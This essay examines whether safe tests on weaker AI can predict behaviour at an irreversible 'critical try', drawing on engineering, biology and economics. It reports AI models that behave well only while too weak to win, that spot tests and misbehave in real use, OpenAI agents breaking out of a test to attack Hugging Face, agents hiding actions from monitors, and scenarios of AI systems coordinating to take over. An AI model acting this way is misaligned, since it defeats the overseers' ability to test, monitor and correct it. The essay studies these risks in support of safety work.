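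The next stage of the failure was harder to reproduce. An Air Force laboratory mixed the two liquids in similar pipes 12 times. Ten tests produced a little heat and no significant rise in pressure. In one, the pressure bulged a steel pipe and would probably have burst the probe's weaker titanium one. Another gave a high reading that may have been an instrument fault. If the true rate of dangerous results is two in 12, a team that ran three tests would have had a 58% chance of seeing none. None of the tests reproduced weightlessness, which the board thought probably made a significant difference.

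Yudkowsky uses Mars Observer as an example of a failure that serious engineers couldn't prevent despite excellent physics and careful testing. The investigation board's report only partly supports his example. It criticised NASA for relying too much on the record of older hardware when the mission was "fundamentally different", and nobody had run the most revealing test. But engineers can run only a few of the tests they might think of, and before the loss they had no particular reason to choose that one.

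Engineers can learn more from a test than whether the part passed, as one of the less likely causes on the board's list shows. In European tests of similar explosive valves, the charge holders had shot out at about 200 metres per second. No American holder had ever done this. But when investigators examined 12 American valves that had fired without trouble, they found that about half the threads holding the charge had worn away in every one, leaving much less margin than a clean record would suggest.

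### Rehearsing a Moon landing

People sometimes succeed at a difficult thing on the first try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example. He thinks people manage this by first working in situations that have lower stakes but are similar enough to teach them what they need to know.

NASA approached the Moon landing in small steps. Robotic probes had already shown that the Moon's surface would bear a lander's weight. In December 1968, Apollo 8 carried a crew around the Moon without a lander. Apollo 9 tested the lander in orbit around the Earth, and Apollo 10 took one to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. When Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, the crew still had to do several things for the first time, but far fewer than if NASA had gone straight to a landing.

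Simulations also helped. In a rehearsal shortly before the flight, controllers called off a landing because of a computer alarm that did not require it. They then worked out which alarms they could safely ignore, so when alarms of the same kind went off during the real descent, they knew they could continue.

The first stage of the Soviet Union's Moon rocket, the N1, had 30 engines, and engineers never fired them all together on the ground. The rocket failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. American engineers did fire the complete first stage of their Moon rocket on a test stand before it flew.

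These cases suggest that rehearsals predict the final attempt better when it differs from them in only a few ways that engineers understand. Mars Observer's valves went from a warm system to a cold one, and from a planned five days to eleven months. Even the best series of rehearsals leaves a last step unrehearsed, and the dispute about AI is over how large that step will be.

### Learning something and learning enough

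Much of the argument over Yudkowsky's 2026 essay on irretrievability was about what he had claimed. Critics, including Christiano, had accused him of sliding from "people must get it right on the first critical try" to "people can't learn anything useful beforehand". His defenders answered that he had only ever doubted whether people would learn enough. One defender compared the critics to someone who tells a painter that selling pictures brings in money, when she was wondering whether she would sell enough to pay the rent.

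Developers can learn a great deal from testing weaker AI systems and still face a large risk at the critical try. Suppose they would have an 80% chance of failing at that try without any tests, and that their work on weaker systems would remove 99% of that risk if every lesson carried over. Full transfer would leave a risk of 0.8%. If nine-tenths of the benefit carried over, the risk would be nearly 9%, and if only half did, about 40%.

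Yudkowsky expects results from safe tests to transfer poorly to the dangerous case, because the two cases differ in the very thing that makes the tests safe. A weak AI may behave well only because it can't yet win, as in the treacherous turns described earlier. He compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, since a thief who is thinking clearly will repay the ten dollars to get the billion.

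The comparison is a good one, but it also shows that a small test can expose a careless or impulsive thief, who may steal the ten dollars. The test fails only with a patient thief. How well tests on weak AI systems predict the behaviour of powerful ones therefore depends partly on which kind of fault the systems have. One reader of the essay saw this as the central question, and asked how likely an AI with the wrong goals is to plan to seize power rather than just cheat at its tasks or behave erratically.

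Another critic of the "first try" argument pointed out that AI systems are already fairly general but still far too weak to overpower humanity. Developers will therefore have many attempts at controlling general AI before they face a system that could, and that system would be better described as the last try than the first. This objection to the wording is fair, but the number of earlier attempts matters less than how closely they resemble the final one.

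A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that an attempt is more of a "first" try the less it resembles all the earlier attempts put together. Suppose people deflect an asteroid after ten years' warning, then face another with six months' warning, and later one too large for all the world's nuclear weapons to deflect. Much of their earlier experience wouldn't help with the third asteroid.

Other readers argued that the timing of a dangerous tendency in AI systems might help people whether it appears early or late. If it appears while the systems are weak, researchers can study it. If it appears only in very capable systems, people can first use slightly less capable ones to do much of the safety research. This is a reasonable hope, but to use the less capable systems this way, people must know that the tendency is absent from those systems and not just hidden, and the two look the same.

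The essay's historical examples show that survivable tests can fail to predict the dangerous case even when able people are trying hard. Its critics give examples where such tests did predict it. Neither set of examples shows how likely the tests are to do so for AI, which is why some readers thought the essay couldn't settle the dispute.

### Four kinds of critical try

In Carlsmith's account, people face a critical try once AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they chose to, because people are then relying on the systems not to do so. He distinguished four ways this situation could arise.

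| Who could take over | How people might avoid the situation |
|---|---|
| One AI system acting alone | Make sure that the rest of the world can always stop any single system |
| Several systems working together | Rely less on AI for protection against other AI, or prevent the systems from coordinating |
| Several systems acting separately within a short time | Preventing coordination is not enough, so this is harder to avoid |
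| Several systems acting separately over a long time | Notice and correct each system's attempt before the next one |

Carlsmith thought people could plausibly avoid the first situation and should try to. The second is harder to avoid, because people may need powerful AI systems to guard against other powerful AI systems, and the systems they rely on might join the others. The third doesn't require any agreement between the systems. A war or natural disaster could give many of them an opportunity to seize power at the same time, or one system's attempt could prompt others to act while they still could. The fourth gives people more time to respond, because if two systems try to seize power six months apart, people have a better chance of dealing with the first before the second begins.

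These distinctions affect which failures people would survive and could therefore study. If no system could win alone, one that tried would probably lose, and researchers could then study a real attempt by a system that thought it might succeed. That would be much better evidence than a laboratory test of a system with no hope of success. It would be weaker evidence about many systems acting together, because nobody would have seen them do so.

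Carlsmith also warned that people may not know when a critical try is happening. NASA knew the date of the Moon landing and could prepare for it, but AI developers might pass the point after which they can't recover from a failure and find out only later, if at all.

### When the system can recognise the test

Some machines behave differently during a test, unlike the oxidiser in Mars Observer's pipes, which would have leaked the same way whether or not anyone was measuring it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted millions of diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where American regulators said the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while driving on ordinary roads.

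An AI system that learned to tell tests from real use could do something similar without being programmed to. Suppose a system misbehaves in 2% of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will measure a rate of 0.2%, while the rate in real use could be close to 2%. Running ten times as many tests would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.2% rate.

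This is worse than the flaw described earlier, which appears only under untested conditions. Testers can deal with that flaw by making their tests more realistic. Here, the system may use any remaining difference to tell the test from reality, and a more capable system will probably be better at finding one. The most important difference may also be impossible to remove, because testers can't safely give a system a real opportunity to take over.

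In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that they had trained models not to break rules covertly. In their tests, the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this awareness, covert rule-breaking became less common, and when they weakened it, more common. They concluded that awareness of the tests might explain part of the improvement.

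The finding means that the fall from 13% to 0.4% can't be taken as a measure of how much safer the models became. The training may still have improved their behaviour in real use as well as in tests. The finding also shows that researchers can sometimes detect the problem and estimate its direction, at least while models write their reasoning in a form people can read.

Volkswagen's critics found out what its cars really emitted by measuring them on the road. Developers can similarly detect ordinary misbehaviour by monitoring AI systems in real use. This doesn't help with an irretrievable failure, because the first real measurement would come too late.

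### Forecasting what a small test will miss

A test can also mislead because it is small. Developers may try a few thousand questions on a model that will later answer millions, so they can easily miss a rare kind of bad answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) tries to predict these failures before they happen.

Their method uses what they call an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a particular question will produce the bad behaviour. An ordinary test records only whether the behaviour occurred. The elicitation probability also shows how close the model came, much as the worn threads did on valves that had fired safely. The forecast works roughly like this:

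1. Choose a behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions, and collect perhaps 1,000 questions like those that users will ask.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each question.
3. Rank the questions, and find how high the probability is at the top 1% and at the top 0.1%.
4. Measure how fast it rises between those two points, and extend the trend to the top 0.001%.
5. Use the result to forecast the worst question in a set of 100,000, since one question in 100,000 is 0.001%.

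As an invented example, suppose the probability of a bad answer is 0.03% for the worst question in 100 and 1.8% for the worst in 1,000. The natural logarithms are about −8 and −4. If the logarithm keeps halving each time the number of questions grows tenfold, it will be −2 for the worst question in 10,000 and −1 for the worst in 100,000, which are probabilities of about 14% and 37%. Developers who asked each of their 1,000 questions once would probably have seen no bad answers, yet the model would give a bad answer to the worst question in 100,000 more than a third of the time.

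Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of this kind by using 900 questions to predict the risk from 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk, so a forecast of one in 10,000 would usually mean a true risk between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. That range is wide, but it is much more useful than knowing only that there were no failures on 900 questions. By the rule of three, that result shows only that the average failure rate is probably below about one in 300.

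This is some of the best evidence that small tests can predict rare failures. It applies to failures that are rare because few questions trigger them. The forecast assumes that the test questions resemble those users will ask, and that the model treats both alike. In Arbital's comparison, the method predicts the contents of a very large barrel from a small sample of the same barrel. It gives no information about a second barrel, such as a much more capable model or one that has started to recognise tests.

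The forecasts also covered only a hundredfold increase in the number of questions. Predicting the worst of 90 million questions from the same 900 would require the trend to hold over a 100,000-fold increase. Developers can check whether it holds in stages as more people use a model, provided the failures along the way are survivable.

### A test that got out of bounds

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test of their hacking ability attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on the attack the following month.

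People who expect good transfer can fairly say they predicted this kind of warning. AI systems did something seriously wrong while they were too weak to cause an irreversible failure, so people could investigate it afterward. Developers can now work from a real example instead of imagined ones.

People who expect poor transfer can point out that the testers were wrong about where the test would end. A test is survivable only if its limits hold or the system can't do irreparable damage when they fail. In this case the limits failed, so safety depended on the system being unable to do such damage. With a sufficiently capable system, the test itself would have been a critical try.

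How much of the learning will carry over depends on whether the changes developers make after the incident also prevent failures that look different, and neither side can show that from one incident.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers could measure transfer by developing a safety method on one generation of AI, writing down how well they expect it to work on the next, and then testing it, repeating this with each new generation. Suppose a method prevents 90% of the failures in the generation it was designed for. The lessons are carrying over well if it prevents 88% in the next generation and 87% in the one after, but not if those figures are 60% and 20%. The predictions should also cover which new kinds of failure will appear, because a method can keep working on the old kinds while the new ones go unnoticed.

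The size of the steps also matters. Ten successful predictions about slightly better models are weaker evidence than three about models that are much better, or that have new abilities and far more freedom to act. Researchers could imitate a large step by developing a method on a very old model and trying it on the newest one they can safely test.

For systems that can recognise tests, researchers should compare how often the system misbehaves in obvious tests, disguised tests and monitored real use. Similar rates in all three would be encouraging. A rate that rises as the test becomes harder to recognise would be strong evidence that test results are a poor guide to behaviour in real use. Researchers can also deliberately train a model to have a hidden fault and ask a separate team to find it. If the team usually misses the fault, its failure to find faults in other models is only weak evidence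 that they have none.

Explaining why a result holds is more useful than another successful test. Once engineers knew how fast oxidiser leaked through a valve, they could estimate what would happen over eleven months from a test of less than two weeks. AI researchers would have similar grounds for confidence if they understood what produces good behaviour in a weak model and could show that the same thing will be present in a strong one. Until they do, each successful test supports predictions about similar systems, but that support weakens as the systems become less similar to the one tested.

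## When a prediction justifies looking, waiting or stopping

When tests can't settle whether a technology would fail disastrously, people still have to decide how to respond to a prediction that it will. They can look harder for the flaw, wait until they know more, or give up the project. Some of these responses sacrifice much more than others, so each becomes worthwhile at a different probability of disaster.

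Suppose a project is worth 100 if it succeeds but causes a loss of 100,000 if it has a fatal flaw. Let *p* be the chance that it has one. Going ahead is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 100,000*p* on average, and stopping is worth 0, so stopping is better than simply going ahead once *p* is above about 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that a review costs 1 and finds half of real flaws, and that managers cancel the project if it finds one. The review saves 50,000*p* on average, so it is worth its cost once *p* is above 1 in 50,000. Two people who put the danger at 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000 differ by a factor of ten, but both should pay for the review, and neither should cancel the project without one.

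Reviews also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly condemns 1% of sound projects, it loses an average of about 1 in forgone benefits, the loss Wildavsky accused regulators of ignoring. That doubles the total cost and raises the threshold to about 4 in 100,000. At that threshold, the review would raise about 500 false alarms for every real flaw it found, and acting on every alarm would still break even. A count of false alarms like Hansen and Tickner's therefore isn't enough to judge whether a foresight policy is worth having.

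Waiting is a third possibility. Suppose a year's delay costs 5, and research during that year would find 90% of real flaws. Leaving out false alarms, the best response is then:

| Chance of a fatal flaw | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 2 in 100,000 | Go ahead |
| From 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Review |
| From 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100 | Wait a year for the research |
| Above about 1 in 100 | Stop |

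Stopping now requires a much stronger prediction than before, because people who can find out more have less reason to give up the benefits.

### What people gain by waiting

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people will approve an irreversible project too readily if they compare its average costs and benefits but ignore what they might learn later. *Option value* is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more.

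Suppose a dam would flood a valley that has a 50% chance of containing a medically valuable plant. Building the dam would gain 60 if the plant is absent and lose 40 if it is present, so building now is worth 10 on average. If botanists can find out within a year, and the delay costs 5, waiting is worth ½ × 60 − 5, or 25. Waiting is therefore better, even though the project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test today.

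If the botanists couldn't learn anything in that year, waiting would be worth only 10 − 5, or 5, and people should build at once. Waiting helps only if somebody will learn something that could change the decision while there is still time to choose. If nobody does any research during a pause, people will face the same question at the end of it. Waiting also achieves little if people can learn about the danger only by taking the risk, as with the black button that might be a trap. It can even be dangerous, for example if an asteroid is approaching.

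### Two economic models

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied this kind of learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one, and each industry decides when to adopt it. The technology may cause a disaster, after which some industries that have adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

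In "Regulating Transformative Technologies", Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt a transformative technology gradually, and usually faster as time goes on. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because it can do more harm. Companies adopt too quickly when they don't bear all the damage from a disaster. Taxing every industry at the same rate would help but generally wouldn't be enough, because the danger differs between industries.

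People in this model learn from a clean record, so they would learn nothing about a flaw that appears only under untested conditions.

Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) considers how long people should use AI if it raises incomes by 10% a year but each year of use carries a 1% chance of human extinction. They can stop whenever they like and keep the gains. At first, they value a year of life at six times their annual consumption.

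One more year of AI gives people 10% more to consume but reduces their expected future by 1%. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. The value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption rises as people grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while staying alive matters at least as much.

The result depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value:

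- If an extra pound is worth half as much when income doubles, people should use AI for 40 years. Their incomes would be 55 times as high, but there would be about a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way.
- If an extra pound is worth a quarter as much when income doubles, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and about a 4% risk of extinction.

If the yearly risk were 2%, they should never start under either assumption. Under the second, even unlimited wealth would justify at most a 1-in-7 chance of extinction. Jones also found that people should accept much larger risks if AI would lengthen their lives, because they would then be risking years of life to gain more years. That argument is weaker if future generations also count.

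The two models suggest opposite timing. Jones's society uses the technology at once and stops when it is rich enough, while Acemoglu and Lensman's adopts it slowly at first and then faster. Jones treats the danger as a known risk that people take again every year, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the technology either is or isn't dangerous and that people gradually learn which. Using either model for a real decision requires first specifying which kind of risk is involved.

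### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Other scientists worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to hold back from two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into bacteria. Berg's group acknowledged that the danger was a matter of judgement and that nobody had demonstrated it.

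The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards, with stricter ones for experiments that seemed riskier. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, quotes the historian Luis Campos, who called the meeting "incredibly messy and human" and said the participants began working on guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued rules in June 1976.

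Researchers then tested the fear by putting DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. Specialists also concluded that the weakened laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s, and within a few years most experiments needed few special precautions.

The pause was a good decision because it was short, it covered only some of the research, and biologists could learn about the danger from experiments that were unlikely to do worse than make a mouse sick. Relatively few laboratories could do the research, which also helped.

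### Mirror bacteria

Biologists faced a harder version of the problem with mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed.

At first, many scientists liked the idea of mirror life. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that *Regenesis*, a book by George Church and Ed Regis, suggested mirror life would be safely separate from everything else. In 2019 a workshop for the US National Science Foundation recommended funding early work. According to Ornes, nobody at the workshop specialised in immunology or infectious disease.

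In 2022, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, took his concerns about mirror cells to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford. Relman hoped other experts would find a mistake in the argument, but none did. A larger group then spent months trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published their conclusions. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, give roughly this argument:

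1. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond poorly to mirror bacteria.
2. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to digest them.
3. Some common nutrients have no handedness, so mirror bacteria could find enough food to grow in many places, including inside animals.
4. They might therefore spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.
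5. Nobody could distribute drugs or resistant crops widely enough to stop them.

Engineers could make mirror bacteria depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard. Once somebody had made a safe version, another scientist could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

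Several of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had wanted to make them. They were giving up their own goal, so their warning is somewhat more credible than a reassurance from physicists who want to run a collider. But failing to disprove a danger is much weaker evidence than demonstrating it, and nobody can check how a mirror bacterium would behave in the wild without making one.

Some scientists think the warning exaggerates the danger. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and probably wouldn't survive well. Others point out that certain sugars already exist in both mirror-image forms and that immune systems recognise both. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks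 that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that a broad ban would delay useful medical research.

Even a low probability of ruin can justify not making mirror bacteria, because people would lose so little by going without them. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without the bacteria. If mirror bacteria would add only 1 to what the alternatives offer, and ruin would mean a loss of 100,000, a 1-in-100,000 chance of ruin is enough to justify not making them. For the project worth 100, the threshold was about 1 in 1,000.

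Adamala and colleagues wanted research on mirror molecules to continue, including studies of how immune systems respond to them. Their critics also want such experiments, which could reveal a good deal about the danger without creating anything that reproduces. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) suggests that scientists might be able to make mirror life in 10 to 30 years, so there is probably time to do these experiments first.

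The hardest disagreement is about mirror versions of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. Mirror ribosomes might produce drugs more cheaply, but Kate Adamala would stop short of making them because she thinks anyone with a working one could get to a mirror cell fairly easily. Zhu thinks the gap between the two is still large. A ban here would give up a more substantial benefit, so people need better evidence about how hard it is to get from a mirror ribosome to a mirror cell.

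By the spring of 2026, UNESCO had recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders had said they wouldn't pay for research leading to such a cell. In March, scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General published a brief on the risks. Funders can slow the work, but a laboratory with its own money could still continue.

### When the most optimistic decides

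The research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in 2026 for preventing mirror life. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND warned that there may be few early signs and that it might already be too late to contain mirror life once the first experiment succeeds. The danger would be the same whoever succeeded, so every laboratory in the world would have to refrain from creating it.

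Suppose 20 laboratories could each make a mirror bacterium, making one would be a disaster, and each laboratory has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe. There is an 88% chance that at least one will go ahead. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. When any one of many actors can do something that affects everybody, the most optimistic one determines whether it happens, even if all of them mean well.

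One proposal is that each actor should give weight to what the others think. A laboratory that alone believes an experiment is safe should suspect that it has made a mistake, and could agree to go ahead only if most of the others approve. This is good advice when the harm would be irreversible. As a general rule for science it would be too restrictive, because a lone researcher is sometimes right and most mistakes are survivable. The proposal also wouldn't restrain someone who wanted a weapon.

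The curse also applies to vetoes. If every member of a group can veto a project, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group will abandon some safe projects. Vetoes make sense when wrongly going ahead would be much worse than wrongly stopping.

### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

The first *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma". AI can improve quickly, so governments may have to act before scientists have much evidence about a new risk. Rules made early may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared when the danger arrives.

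Deciding in advance what will trigger a response can ease the dilemma. For example, a government could require stronger safeguards once a model passes a particular test of its ability to help make weapons. If no model ever passed, the government would avoid most of the burden of those safeguards. But the test must reveal the danger while there is still time to act, and people who expect poor transfer doubt that it would.

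In 2024 Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang and other researchers called for AI policy to follow scientific evidence and for more work to produce that evidence. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of proof would lead governments to neglect real dangers. They pointed out that tobacco companies had delayed regulation by demanding more evidence. They also noted that AI companies hold much of the relevant information, so governments may have to require its release before they can base policy on evidence.

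The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Both support measures that help outsiders learn what AI systems can do, such as disclosure rules and protection for independent researchers. In terms of the earlier example, they mostly agree about paying for a review but disagree more about how much evidence a government needs before restricting anything.

### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

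Ideally, OpenAI wants this documentation to be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI proposes making such an argument before a model is finished, which is sensible if a model could do serious harm during training.

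卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

The written dissent resembles the formal debates that Häfele wanted for reactors. If three reviewers each independently find half of real flaws, together they will find 87.5%. If each wrongly objects to 1% of sound runs, together they will stop about 3%. In practice they won't be fully independent, because they will all read the same documents. OpenAI admitted that it would be difficult to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make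 training AI models safer* adds that these guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not models in use.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after publishing its proposal. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had cut off internet access and set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. The pause therefore produced useful information, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported other weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

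In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they had less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Two days after signing the agreements, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that models now had to pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to release. It accepted that this would slow its releases.

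A company that waits on its own bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose five companies would each run an independent 1-in-1,000 risk of ruin. If one stops, the total risk falls only from about 0.5% to 0.4%, and that company may lose its customers to the others. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its pause when it proposed industry-wide limits on 30 November. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building systems above an agreed level of ability.

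The companies would first need a way to measure that level. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements in reasoning. OpenAI's published figures came from internal code, which outsiders couldn't check, and OpenAI didn't specify who would enforce the limits.
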